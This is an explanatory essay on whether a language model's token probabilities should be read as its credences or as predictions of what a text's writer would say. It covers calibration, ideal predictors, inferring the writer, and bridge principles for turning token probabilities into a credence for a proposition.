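# Token Probabilities as Credences or as Predictions of What a Writer Would Say

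## What a token probability is, and two ways to read it

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:", a model might assign 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.05 to other words. One natural reading of the 0.80 is that the model is 80% sure Canberra is the capital. Another is that the model estimates an 80% chance that the author of this particular text will write "Canberra". The two can differ because people sometimes write a wrong answer by mistake, as a joke, or as an option for a quiz.

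Both interpretations are widely used, and people who adopt one often don't mention the other. Both are tempting because of how a model computes a token probability and how developers train the model.

### Where the number comes from

Models handle text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the computation. A neural network turns the input tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers, and ends with one raw score (a "logit") for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If token *k* has score $x_k$, its probability is

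$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, which the user sets. Low temperatures exaggerate the differences between tokens' probabilities, and high ones shrink them. In the Australian example (treating the leftover 0.05 as a single token), a temperature of 0.5 would change the 0.80 to 0.96, and a temperature of 2 would change it to 0.59. The model and the question are the same in all three cases, so we have to fix *T* before we can read the number as a measurement. Keeling and Street suggest the value that developers used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice. Here, "token probability" means the probability at that setting.

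Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, or "logprob". A probability of 0.80 has a logprob of −0.22, and logprobs nearer zero mean higher probabilities. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The examples here use one-token answers.

The scores come from pretraining. Developers give the network an enormous collection of texts, and at each position it assigns probabilities to the next token. The network's penalty at each position, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this penalty.

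What does a network have to do to make this penalty as small as possible? Let $q(x)$ be the share of texts with a given opening that continue with token *x*, and let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for it. The average loss is

$$L(p) = -\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) = -\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how the texts continue.

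Suppose that of every 100 texts that open with the question about Australia, 80 continue with "Canberra" and 20 with "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" the rest has an average loss of 0.50. Giving "Canberra" 0.60 raises the average loss to 0.59, and giving it 0.99 raises it to 0.93, because the loss on the 20 "Sydney" texts is then so large. The calculation depends on how often each answer appears in the texts, not on where the Australian parliament sits. If half the texts continued with "Sydney", the best probability for "Canberra" would be 0.50.

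*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) calls a model that reaches this minimum an ideal estimator. Such a model exactly reproduces the distribution its training texts came from, which real models only approximate. Most long openings never occur twice, so a model can't just count continuations. It has to generalise from similar texts, and learning facts helps it do this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest well requires the procedure for multiplying. A good predictor of what people write about the world therefore ends up with a lot of information about the world, which gives the credence interpretation some plausibility even though the training objective concerns only text.

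### What post-training changes

All of the above applies to a base model, which has only been through pretraining. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further using instructions, human preferences or rewards.

Wagner and Abend separate two kinds of post-training that affect the probabilities differently. In the first, developers supply example requests with good responses and keep using log loss. The argument about matching still holds, but the texts to match are now responses selected for being helpful. In the second, a reward scores each response, and the model can get the most reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring one. (Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the earlier probabilities.) Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model earns a reward for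 each correct guess. Its best policy is to answer "heads" every time, so training pushes the token probability of "heads" towards 1, while the chance of heads stays at 0.60. For a model trained on rewards, then, the log-loss argument no longer establishes what the token probability estimates, and results about base models may not apply.

### The two readings

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.80 that Canberra is the capital of Australia is fairly confident that it is, but wouldn't be shocked to learn otherwise.

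On the *credence reading*, the probability on an answer token expresses the model's credence in that answer. In the example, the model believes to degree 0.80 that Canberra is the capital of Australia. On the *writer reading*, the probability is the model's estimate of how likely the text's author is to write that answer. In the example, the model estimates a 0.80 chance that the author will write "Canberra" next.

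The same number can be read as the probability that the answer is Canberra or as the probability that the next word will be "Canberra". Either proposition can be true without the other. If the text continues with "Sydney", the second is false, but the first is unaffected. The two probabilities can still be equal, for instance when the model is predicting an author who certainly knows the answer and will give it honestly.

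Wagner and Abend give an example in which the two readings plainly conflict. They imagine a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth in the same proportions as American adults in a 2022 survey: 80% "round", 10% "flat" and 10% "not sure". These probabilities are about right as a forecast of what a randomly chosen respondent would answer, but they are terrible as credences, since nobody with access to the scientific evidence should give a flat Earth one chance in ten.

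The same distinction applies to calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call a model calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. Whether a model meets this definition depends on which outcomes are counted. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to one answer for each of a thousand questions from a quiz forum. The forum's members write that answer 80% of the time, but it is correct only 55% of the time. The model is calibrated if its probabilities are read as predictions of what members write, but overconfident by 25 percentage points if they are read as credences about which answer is correct.

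Good calibration against the facts also would not be enough to show which reading is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs.

### Who reads it which way

The credence reading is common in advice to programmers. Dong (2025), in the Google tutorial *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, calls logprobs "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and shows how to accept a model's classification only when its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. In one of Dong's examples, the model classifies a sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The choice of reading matters little in such cases, because a sentence is neutral more or less when competent readers would call it neutral.

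OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) uses both readings without commenting on the difference. In one example, a model sorting news headlines by subject gives 97% to "Art" for a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, and the guide treats this as the model's confidence in the classification. In another, a model completes sentences as a user types, and gives 97% to "because" after "My least favorite TV show is Breaking Bad". Only the writer reading fits this example, since there is nothing for the model to be 97% sure of except that "because" comes next. The same is true of most tokens in any text.

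Researchers who evaluate models also tend to speak of confidence. Keeling and Street argue that these researchers generally mean it literally, because they attribute to models credences in all sorts of propositions, such as ones about who directed a film. If they attributed only credences of the form "token *t* follows text *s*", the talk could be read as shorthand for the token probability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) still averages the log-probabilities of all the ordinary tokens in a model's messages and uses the result as a measure of the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues, who took answer probabilities as evidence of what models know, were more careful and listed as a limitation that their work does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

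*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the clearest early statement of the writer reading. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each by a single author. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network to predict the text without labeling the articles by author. About a third of the articles the network then generated fitted the first type of author, about a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the type that believed everything. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

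So the probability this network gave to a proposition depended on which author it had inferred from the text so far. Andreas concludes that when authors with incompatible beliefs wrote the training texts, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a proposition. The beliefs belong to the authors it models. The experiment shows how a predictor can work without any opinion of its own. It can't show that large models work only this way, because the toy world contained nothing except what its authors asserted, so tracking the truth would not have helped the network predict. In real text, tracking the truth often does help, as with multiplication.

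Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend the idea to assistants. On their account, post-training refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the model learned to simulate in pretraining. They think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to this character, as one would to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the model itself. If they are right, the writer reading still applies after post-training, and the writer whose next words the model predicts is now the Assistant. Even so, the model's uncertainty about a character is not the character's own uncertainty. A model could give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 because it puts some weight on the speaker being a geographer and some on the speaker being a bluffer, even though neither would feel any doubt.

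Wagner and Abend draw the strongest conclusion, that it is a "category error" to compare token probabilities with the rate of correct answers. Other researchers find that the probabilities are higher than that rate and call this a failure of calibration. Wagner and Abend argue that a model trained to give the best response should concentrate its probability on its best guess. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer instead, such as "70%". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also lists a probability written as text separately from token probabilities. A stated probability is at least explicitly about the answer, but the model generates that text too, and nothing guarantees that it is accurate.

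### What hangs on the choice

The two readings have different consequences for using the number as a confidence score. Suppose a company follows the tutorial and automatically accepts every answer above 90%. If the number is a calibrated credence in the answer, at most about one accepted answer in ten will be wrong. If it estimates what a writer would say, the threshold selects answers that writers agree on, including popular misconceptions. The company would then need to check the scores against correct answers on its own kind of question before relying on them. OpenAI gives much the same advice after an example in which an article only partly covers two questions, and a model puts over 99% on its verdict about whether the article fully answers each one.

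The two readings also lead to different conclusions when a model says something false. Suppose the text about Australia comes from a forum full of careless players, and the model puts 0.60 on "Sydney". On the credence reading, the model is wrong about Australia, and its developers should look for a gap in what it has learned. On the writer reading, the model may be right about the forum, and it may give "Canberra" 0.99 when the text looks like an atlas. The choice of reading affects judgements of honesty too. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any of it. To call the answer "Sydney" dishonest in that sense, one would have to know that the model represents Canberra as the capital, and the 0.60 is evidence about that only if it is a credence.

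## When predicting the writer gives the probability that a claim is true

A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 as the capital of Australia may be mistaken about the capital, or it may be correctly predicting what someone on a careless forum would write. To tell which, we need to know how a prediction about a writer depends on the facts the writer is writing about. We can state this dependence exactly for an ideal predictor, one that makes the best possible use of its training texts. Real models only approximate the ideal, but it shows when the writer reading and the credence reading give the same number.

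### What an ideal predictor would output

To minimise its log loss, a model has to give each continuation a probability equal to the share of texts that continue that way. It can rarely find that share by counting, so it has to estimate the share under uncertainty about who is writing and what is true.

Write *c* for the text so far, *s* for a possible writer (with particular beliefs, aims and habits), *w* for a possible state of the facts, and *a* for an answer. Suppose the predictor's evidence supports a probability $P(s,w\mid c)$ for each pairing of writer and facts, and that writer *s* would give answer *a* with probability $P(a\mid s,w,c)$ if *w* held. The predictor's expected loss is then

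$$-\sum_{s,w}P(s,w\mid c)\sum_a P(a\mid s,w,c)\ln p(a)=-\sum_a\Big[\sum_{s,w}P(s,w\mid c)\,P(a\mid s,w,c)\Big]\ln p(a)$$

The right-hand side has the form $-\sum q\ln p$ again, with the bracket in place of the share *q*. So the loss is lowest when $p(a)$ equals the bracket. If knowing who is writing doesn't change how likely the facts are, the result is

$$p(a\mid c)=\sum_s\sum_w P(s\mid c)\,P(w\mid c)\,P(a\mid s,w,c)$$

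For each pairing, the predictor multiplies how likely that writer is given the text, how likely that fact is given what the model has learned, and how likely the writer would be to give the answer if that were the fact. Then it adds up the products. (The writer and the facts aren't always independent. The existence of someone writing an obituary is good evidence that its subject has died, and in such cases $P(w\mid c)$ has to become $P(w\mid s,c)$. For capital cities the difference is small.)

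Other researchers use similar sums. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write the probability of a text as an average over the belief states of its possible writers. They expect a Viking hero to be more likely to write "We swung our swords" than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, average over speakers' emotions, beliefs and goals in conversation. To explain how models pick up a task from a few examples, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) averages over hidden "concepts" that run through a document.

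These versions have no separate term for the facts. In Merrill and colleagues' formula, *w* is what a speaker believes, and its weight is the chance that a contributor to the training texts believes it. They prove that if speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe, one sentence entails another exactly when a speaker who has just written the first is as likely to write the second as to repeat the first. The probabilities therefore carry information about which claims follow from which, but this could hold even if all the speakers believed the Earth was flat. The facts need a separate term only because a model's evidence is limited. With unlimited text on a question, a predictor could match the share of writers who give each answer without working out which answer is right.

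### Inferring the writer

Training texts rarely come with a description of their writers' beliefs. Andreas proposed in 2022 that a model infers its weights on writers from the text itself. His account uses a standard philosophical picture of action, in which a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and puts it into words. The model receives only the words, but because one person's beliefs tend to be consistent with one another, it can predict better by inferring the beliefs and aims behind them. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, and to predict the rest of the sentence well, a model has to predict what else such a person would believe.

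Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the words the models predict. His toy encyclopedia illustrates both claims, and he adds evidence from less artificial text. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

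Andreas also describes a 2021 study by Li and colleagues of models given laboratory instructions and text adventures. The researchers could decode the state of objects from the models' internal representations with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the representation of a beaker to "empty", the model never then wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as a representation of belief, but it could equally be one of the facts, since the narrator of a laboratory protocol generally knows what is in the beaker.

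One of Andreas's examples does separate what a character believes from what is true. A version of GPT-3 continued a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that Pat is wrong and explained why. This is a single example, and Andreas is clear that the models of the time often failed at such tasks.

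In later work, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that models would learn to infer authors because people are consistent, so knowing who is writing makes the text easier to predict, but it still treats this as a hypothesis. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks inside 12 pretrained models for the weights they give to possible writers. Each prompt is a list of first-person statements that a certain persona would make. The researchers average a model's internal state over long lists for each persona, then describe its state partway through a list as a weighted mixture of those averages. They interpret the weights as the model's belief about which persona is speaking, and a shift towards one persona as the model resolving its uncertainty. Their method forces the weights to add up to 1, so the resemblance to a probability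 distribution is partly built in.

Kang and colleagues compared the probabilities that seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave to replies in five collections of conversations. If a model's probabilities match how people write, it should on average give human replies about the same probability as replies it generates itself. The base models came close to this. The instruction-tuned versions gave their own replies very high probabilities and human replies much lower ones. We can therefore reasonably treat a base model's probabilities as estimates of what people would write, at least on average. The comparison can't establish that the models reach those estimates by inferring who is speaking.

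### Two ways to reach 0.80

The same token probability can come from uncertainty about the writer or from uncertainty about the world. The two cases below use invented numbers. In both, the text is a question about the capital of Australia, and the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.80.

In case A, the model has settled the fact and its credence in Canberra is 1. It doesn't know who is writing. Of the likely writers, 70% are careful and would write "Canberra" with probability 0.98, and 30% are careless and would write it with probability 0.38. The sum is

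$$0.70\times0.98+0.30\times0.38=0.686+0.114=0.80$$

In case B, every likely writer knows the capital and will give it honestly, but the model is only 80% sure that the capital is Canberra. The sum is

$$0.80\times1+0.20\times0=0.80$$

In case B the token probability is the model's credence. In case A it is 20 percentage points below the model's credence, so someone who took it for a credence would wrongly conclude that the model is uncertain about Australia.

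New information changes the probability differently in the two cases. If the model learned that the writer is careful, the probability would rise to 0.98 in case A and stay at 0.80 in case B. If it learned for certain that Canberra is the capital, the probability would rise to 1 in case B and stay at 0.80 in case A. In case A, an earlier answer from the same writer also changes the probability. Suppose the writer has just answered another question correctly, which a careful writer had a 0.98 chance of doing and a careless writer a 0.38 chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the writer is careful rises from 0.70 to 0.686/0.80, or about 0.86, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.89. Researchers use differences like these to tell the cases apart, by changing who seems to be writing or by asking a model to predict a pair of answers.

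### When the readings agree

Most real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Let *k* be the model's credence that Canberra is the capital. Let *h* be the probability that the writer, whoever it is, writes "Canberra" if that is correct, and *m* the probability that the writer does so if it is not. Then the sum over writers and facts reduces to

$$p=hk+m(1-k)$$

Case A has *k* = 1 and *h* = 0.80. Case B has *k* = 0.80, *h* = 1 and *m* = 0. A probability of 0.80 could also come from a credence of 0.93 with *h* = 0.85 and *m* = 0.10. So we can't work out the credence from the token probability without also knowing how reliable the model takes the writer to be. Even that isn't enough when *h* equals *m*, because *k* then drops out of the equation and the token probability carries no information about the model's credence. This happens if the text is a novel set in an alternative Australia governed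 from Melbourne, where the characters will say "Melbourne" whatever the real capital is.

For *p* to equal *k* whatever the value of *k*, *h* must be 1 and *m* must be 0, which means the writer must give an answer whenever it is correct and never when it is not. Writers who are informed and sincere come close to this. They must be both, because people who know the answer can joke or lie, and, as Merrill and colleagues note, speakers who write only what they believe will still write falsehoods if some of their beliefs are false.

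### A coin, seen and unseen

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), the first version of *Express Your Doubts*, uses a biased coin to analyse the problem. In its framework, the prompt establishes what the writer knows and is trying to do. Wagner and Abend treat the writer's aim as a function that turns beliefs into text, because a writer with the same belief will choose different words depending on whether they want to report, guess or deceive.

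A coin lands heads 70% of the time. In one prompt, the writer has seen the toss and always reports it faithfully. The writer is certain of the result, but the prompt doesn't include it, so the model's ideal probability for "heads" is 0.7.

In another prompt, the writer knows about the bias but hasn't seen the toss, and is trying to guess correctly. Always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A rational writer therefore always guesses heads, and a model that predicts this writer should give "heads" a probability of 1, even though the writer and the model both still have a credence of 0.7 in heads.

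In a third prompt, someone asks the writer for the chance of heads, and the writer answers "70%". The 0.7 is now part of the text. The probability the model assigns to the tokens of "70%" is a different number and may be close to 1.

The guessing prompt is the most difficult case for the credence reading, because it makes a model look certain when nobody is. This problem doesn't depend on training with rewards, since a base model that has read many sensible guesses should predict more of them, and so concentrate its probability on the most likely answer. Real people guess less consistently, so Wagner and Abend add up the probabilities of the different ways in which a writer might guess. For example, if 90% of writers always guessed heads and the other 10% guessed heads 70% of the time, the probability of "heads" would be 0.97. The remaining 0.03 reflects how writers guess, not the coin's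 chance of landing tails.

A small change in wording can move a prompt from one kind of case to another. Wagner and Abend discuss two prompts from a study of grammar. One is the opening "The keys to the cabinet", and a model's probability for "are" should match how often people write "are" next. The other quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next. If "are" is the most common continuation, it is the correct answer to that question, and its probability should be close to 1. The researchers who ran the study treated a gap between the two probabilities as a shortcoming of the models, but on Wagner and Abend's analysis, an ideal model would have the gap too.

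*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found something similar with games of chance and other scenarios in which theory fixes the probability of each outcome. Two models always gave a valid answer, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones. This would be expected if the models were predicting a guess, but a simple bias toward certain words would also explain it. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models favour "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, apparently because "heads" is more common in the training texts.

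### Are both conditions necessary?

In the case of the seen toss, the token probability matches the chance of heads because the writer believes the truth about the toss and reports that belief faithfully. Together, these two conditions guarantee the match.

Suppose 70 of 100 tosses land heads. If the writers are honest but misread one toss in ten, they report heads for 63 of the 70 heads and 3 of the 30 tails, so an ideal predictor gives "heads" a probability of 0.66. If they instead read every toss correctly, but a fifth of those who see tails write "heads" anyway, they report heads 76 times, and the predictor gives 0.76. In each example, the failure of one condition is enough to make the predictor's probability differ from 0.70, the share of tosses that landed heads.

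Still, these conditions are not necessary, because errors can cancel out. If 6 of the writers who saw heads report tails, and 6 of those who saw tails report heads, the total is still 70 reports of heads, although 12 reports are false. But this depends on the coin's bias. With the same error rates, a fair coin would produce about 56 reports of heads in 100 tosses. Errors can also cancel out for any coin if writers misread every toss and then lie about what they think they saw, since they then always write the truth. For the match to hold in general, the reports must match the facts, and the only realistic way to get this is for writers to believe correctly and report faithfully.

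Writers can be informed and sincere and still not report faithfully, because they may leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend mention research showing that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom say that a banana is yellow. Merrill and colleagues account for such omissions in a more realistic model of speakers, who weigh how much the listener learns from a sentence against the effort of producing it. Such speakers are unlikely to say something true that adds nothing. The problem is smaller after a direct question like the one about Australia, because the writer has a reason to state even an obvious answer.

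When writers make mistakes, the share who give an answer can be a poor guide to how confident one should be in it. Wagner and Abend point out that this share can be too low. Suppose that 101 people answer a two-option question independently, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. An ideal predictor of one person's answer should give the correct option a probability of 0.60, while someone who has seen all the answers can be nearly certain which option is correct. The majority is this reliable only if people's mistakes are independent. A popular misconception can make the majority wrong, and then the share who give the wrong answer is higher than the confidence it deserves.

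### How uncertainty about the world enters the prediction

A prediction about what a writer will say can also be a prediction about the facts. In the seen toss, the writer knows the result, so all the uncertainty in the 0.7 is the model's uncertainty about the coin. The same is true of much ordinary text. A reporter knows the final score when writing up a match, and an encyclopedia's author has looked up a composer's year of birth. A model may be certain what kind of author it is predicting and still spread its probability over several years of birth, because it is uncertain about the year itself.

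The best argument for the credence reading is that when writers are reliable, the most accurate prediction of what they will write is also the probability that the claim is true, so both readings are correct. Because the log loss rewards a model for matching its training texts, training on careful reference works amounts to training the model to have accurate credences about what those works report.

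*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal, which for a language model could be predicting text. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we came to track the truth in some areas because doing so was useful. Knowing the facts can help a model predict even writers who get them wrong. For example, the correct answer to 347 × 28 is 9,716, and a pupil who forgets to carry a digit will get an answer that differs from it predictably, so knowing the correct answer helps to predict the wrong one.

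The argument shows only that the model's uncertainty about the world affects the token probability, not that the two are equal. In case A, the model's certainty about Canberra is one of the inputs to the 0.80, but someone who has only the output can't see it. The sum over writers and facts describes what an ideal predictor outputs. A network could approximate the total without computing the parts separately, and then it might not contain a distinct quantity corresponding to *k*.

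The argument is also weakest for questions that nobody can yet answer. Suppose all well-informed commentators think a candidate has a 70% chance of winning next month's election. Nearly all of them will name that candidate if asked who will win, so an ideal predictor of a column written before the vote should give the name a probability close to 1. But the writer of a news report dated the day after the vote knows the result, so a predictor of that report with the same information as the commentators should give the name a probability of 0.70.

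## Turning token probabilities into one number for a proposition

A model asked for the capital of Australia gives some probability to "Canberra", but also to "canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, I think". A credence is in the proposition that all of these express, so we need a rule for getting from token probabilities to a credence. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle. Different rules can give quite different numbers for the same model and question.

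The usual approach is to put the proposition as a yes-or-no question. Suppose we ask a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its probabilities for the next token are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Equivalents of "Yes", such as "yes" and "sure" | 0.15 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| Equivalents of "No" | 0.05 |
| "probably" | 0.08 |
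| Everything else | 0.07 |

### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street consider three principles, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. Under the *simple* principle, the credence in a proposition *X* is the probability of "Yes" after a question $s_X$ that asks whether *X* is true:

$$cr(X)=p(\text{Yes}\mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.55. But "sure" affirms the proposition as much as "Yes" does, and there is no good reason to count one and ignore the other. The *additive* principle therefore sums over the set *A* of all tokens that mean yes:

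$$cr(X)=\sum_{t\in A}p(t\mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.70. The same rule applied to the denials gives 0.15, so the two add up to only 0.85, whereas someone who is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital should be 30% sure that it isn't. Part of the shortfall comes from irrelevant tokens. Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke", and a model does give such tokens a little probability after almost any question. The *normalised* principle leaves them out by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials, where *D* is the set of tokens that mean no:

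$$cr(X)=\frac{\sum_{t\in A}p(t\mid s_X)}{\sum_{t\in A}p(t\mid s_X)+\sum_{t\in D}p(t\mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.70/0.85, or 0.82.

Keeling and Street also reject this principle, because it leaves out words like "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". It keeps "Yes" and drops "triangle" because "Yes" expresses an attitude to the proposition. "Probably" also expresses one, so it should be kept too. In an extreme case, a model might give "Yes" 0.08, "No" 0.02 and "unlikely" 0.90. The normalised principle would set its credence at 0.80, and would do the same if the word with 0.90 were "probably".

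Putting the hedges back in is hard because each one comes with two numbers, the probability of the word and the degree of confidence it expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them. One could try to translate the words into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether models do this consistently, by giving a model a number, asking for a word that fits it, and then asking what number the word stands for. If "probably" means 0.70, "Yes" means 1 and "No" means 0, the average over the relevant answers in the table is (0.70 + 0.08 × 0.70)/0.93, or 0.81. But people say "yes" to things they aren't certain of. If "Yes" means 0.95 and "No" means 0.05, the average falls to 0.78. Both averages depend on what the words are taken to mean, which can't be determined from the token probabilities.

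Their other objection is that the probability can depend on how the question is worded. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, but models can give "Yes" a different probability after each. If one wording gives 0.82 and another 0.74, a bridge principle that uses only the first value is arbitrary.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

The normalised ratio has defenders. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose it as the definition of credence for language models, under the name Minimal Assent Connection. (Neither they nor Keeling and Street discuss the other paper.) The question is always "Is it the case that *p*?", and the answers can be several tokens long, so "I couldn't agree more" counts as assent. If $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways to assent and $ds(p)$ the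 total for all the ways to dissent, then

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

The division corrects for replies that avoid the question, such as saying that as an AI it can't address such issues, because their probability has no bearing on how strongly the model believes *p*. Hofweber and colleagues also consider forcing the model to answer "yes" or "no", but they prefer not to because this changes either the model or the text it is continuing, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. For practical work they suggest an approximation that uses only the tokens "yes" and "no". In the table this gives 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85, which is fairly close to the full ratio. How close it comes for a real model has to be tested.

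They deliberately leave out hedged answers, including confident ones like "I am certain that *p*". They do this because a rational speaker's hedges should match her credences, so that she calls herself certain only when her credence is very high, and we may want to check whether a model meets this standard. We can't check that if its hedges were already used to calculate its credence. They suggest treating "I am quite sure that *p*" as two claims, *p* itself and a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and counting only the first as assent.

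This is a good reason to record hedges separately, but it doesn't show that the unhedged answers are enough to measure the credence. They probably are in the table. If we count "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, the average lies between 0.75 and 0.84 whatever number between 0 and 1 we assign to "probably", so leaving the word out changes the result little. But in the case with 0.90 on "unlikely", the ratio depends on a tenth of the probability and ignores the answer the model would nearly always give. So hedges are a serious objection to the definition unless they are rare.

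Another option is to add a third category. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimate beliefs from a model's internal states and classify each statement as true, false or neither, without rescaling true and false to add up to 1. We could similarly report the table as 0.75 assent, 0.16 dissent and 0.09 hedged. This keeps more information, but it gives three numbers, and a credence is a single number.

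The definition handles synonyms and irrelevant tokens by construction, but it doesn't answer the objection about paraphrases. Fixing the wording as "Is it the case that *p*?" makes the definition precise without explaining why that wording should reveal the model's credence better than "Is it true that *p*?" would. Negation raises a related problem. To find the credence that Canberra is *not* the capital, we have to ask a new question, and the result may be 0.30 when consistency with 0.82 requires 0.18. Hofweber and colleagues attribute such a mismatch to a failure of the model's rationality, not a flaw in their definition. A sceptic could equally conclude that the numbers don't measure a credence, and the mismatch alone can't show which view is right.

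One response is to use many questions. Keeling and Street mention pooling answers across paraphrases, but ask for an independent reason to think the result would track a credence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) might help provide one. It fits a statistical model in which a single hidden belief about each case explains many different responses, then tests how well that belief predicts further responses. For the most capable models, the answer to one question asking for a probability achieves over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the responses. For weak models, the share is much lower. If answers to different questions predict one another this well, it is more reasonable to speak of a single quantity behind them, at least in the most capable models.

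Hofweber and colleagues also limit their definition to "revealed" belief, meaning belief that shows in answers to questions, and they accept that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. They argue that base models generally have no beliefs for the definition to measure, while models trained to be truthful might well have them.

### Competition between wordings

Questions without a yes-or-no answer make the problem of synonyms worse. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "USA" when the options are "USA" and "Canada", but to "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA". The ranking changes only because "U.S. of A." is a rare phrase, which has to share the probability of the right answer with "United States", "USA" and every other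 name for the country.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer *y* after the question *x* by its probability after a generic prompt $x_0$, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_0)}$$

A rare phrase has a low probability after both, so its rarity largely cancels out. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58%. For each of the eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 tested, the corrected score was the best or joint best method on 63% to 87% of the test sets.

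They also checked that competition was the cause. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" roughly 55 times the probability of "it was 3:30AM", although both are sensible explanations. They then put each explanation first and measured the probability of the same words about the bar closing. Those words were equally probable after either explanation, since with only one string to score, no wordings could compete.

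The correction is for choosing between answers and doesn't produce a credence. An answer with a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.001 after the generic prompt scores 20. This score measures how much the question raises the answer's probability relative to the generic prompt, not how likely the answer is.

We can often tell that competition between wordings hasn't changed which answer comes first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) includes a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would only reach 0.45. Competing wordings can't change which answer comes first if the leftover probability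 is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

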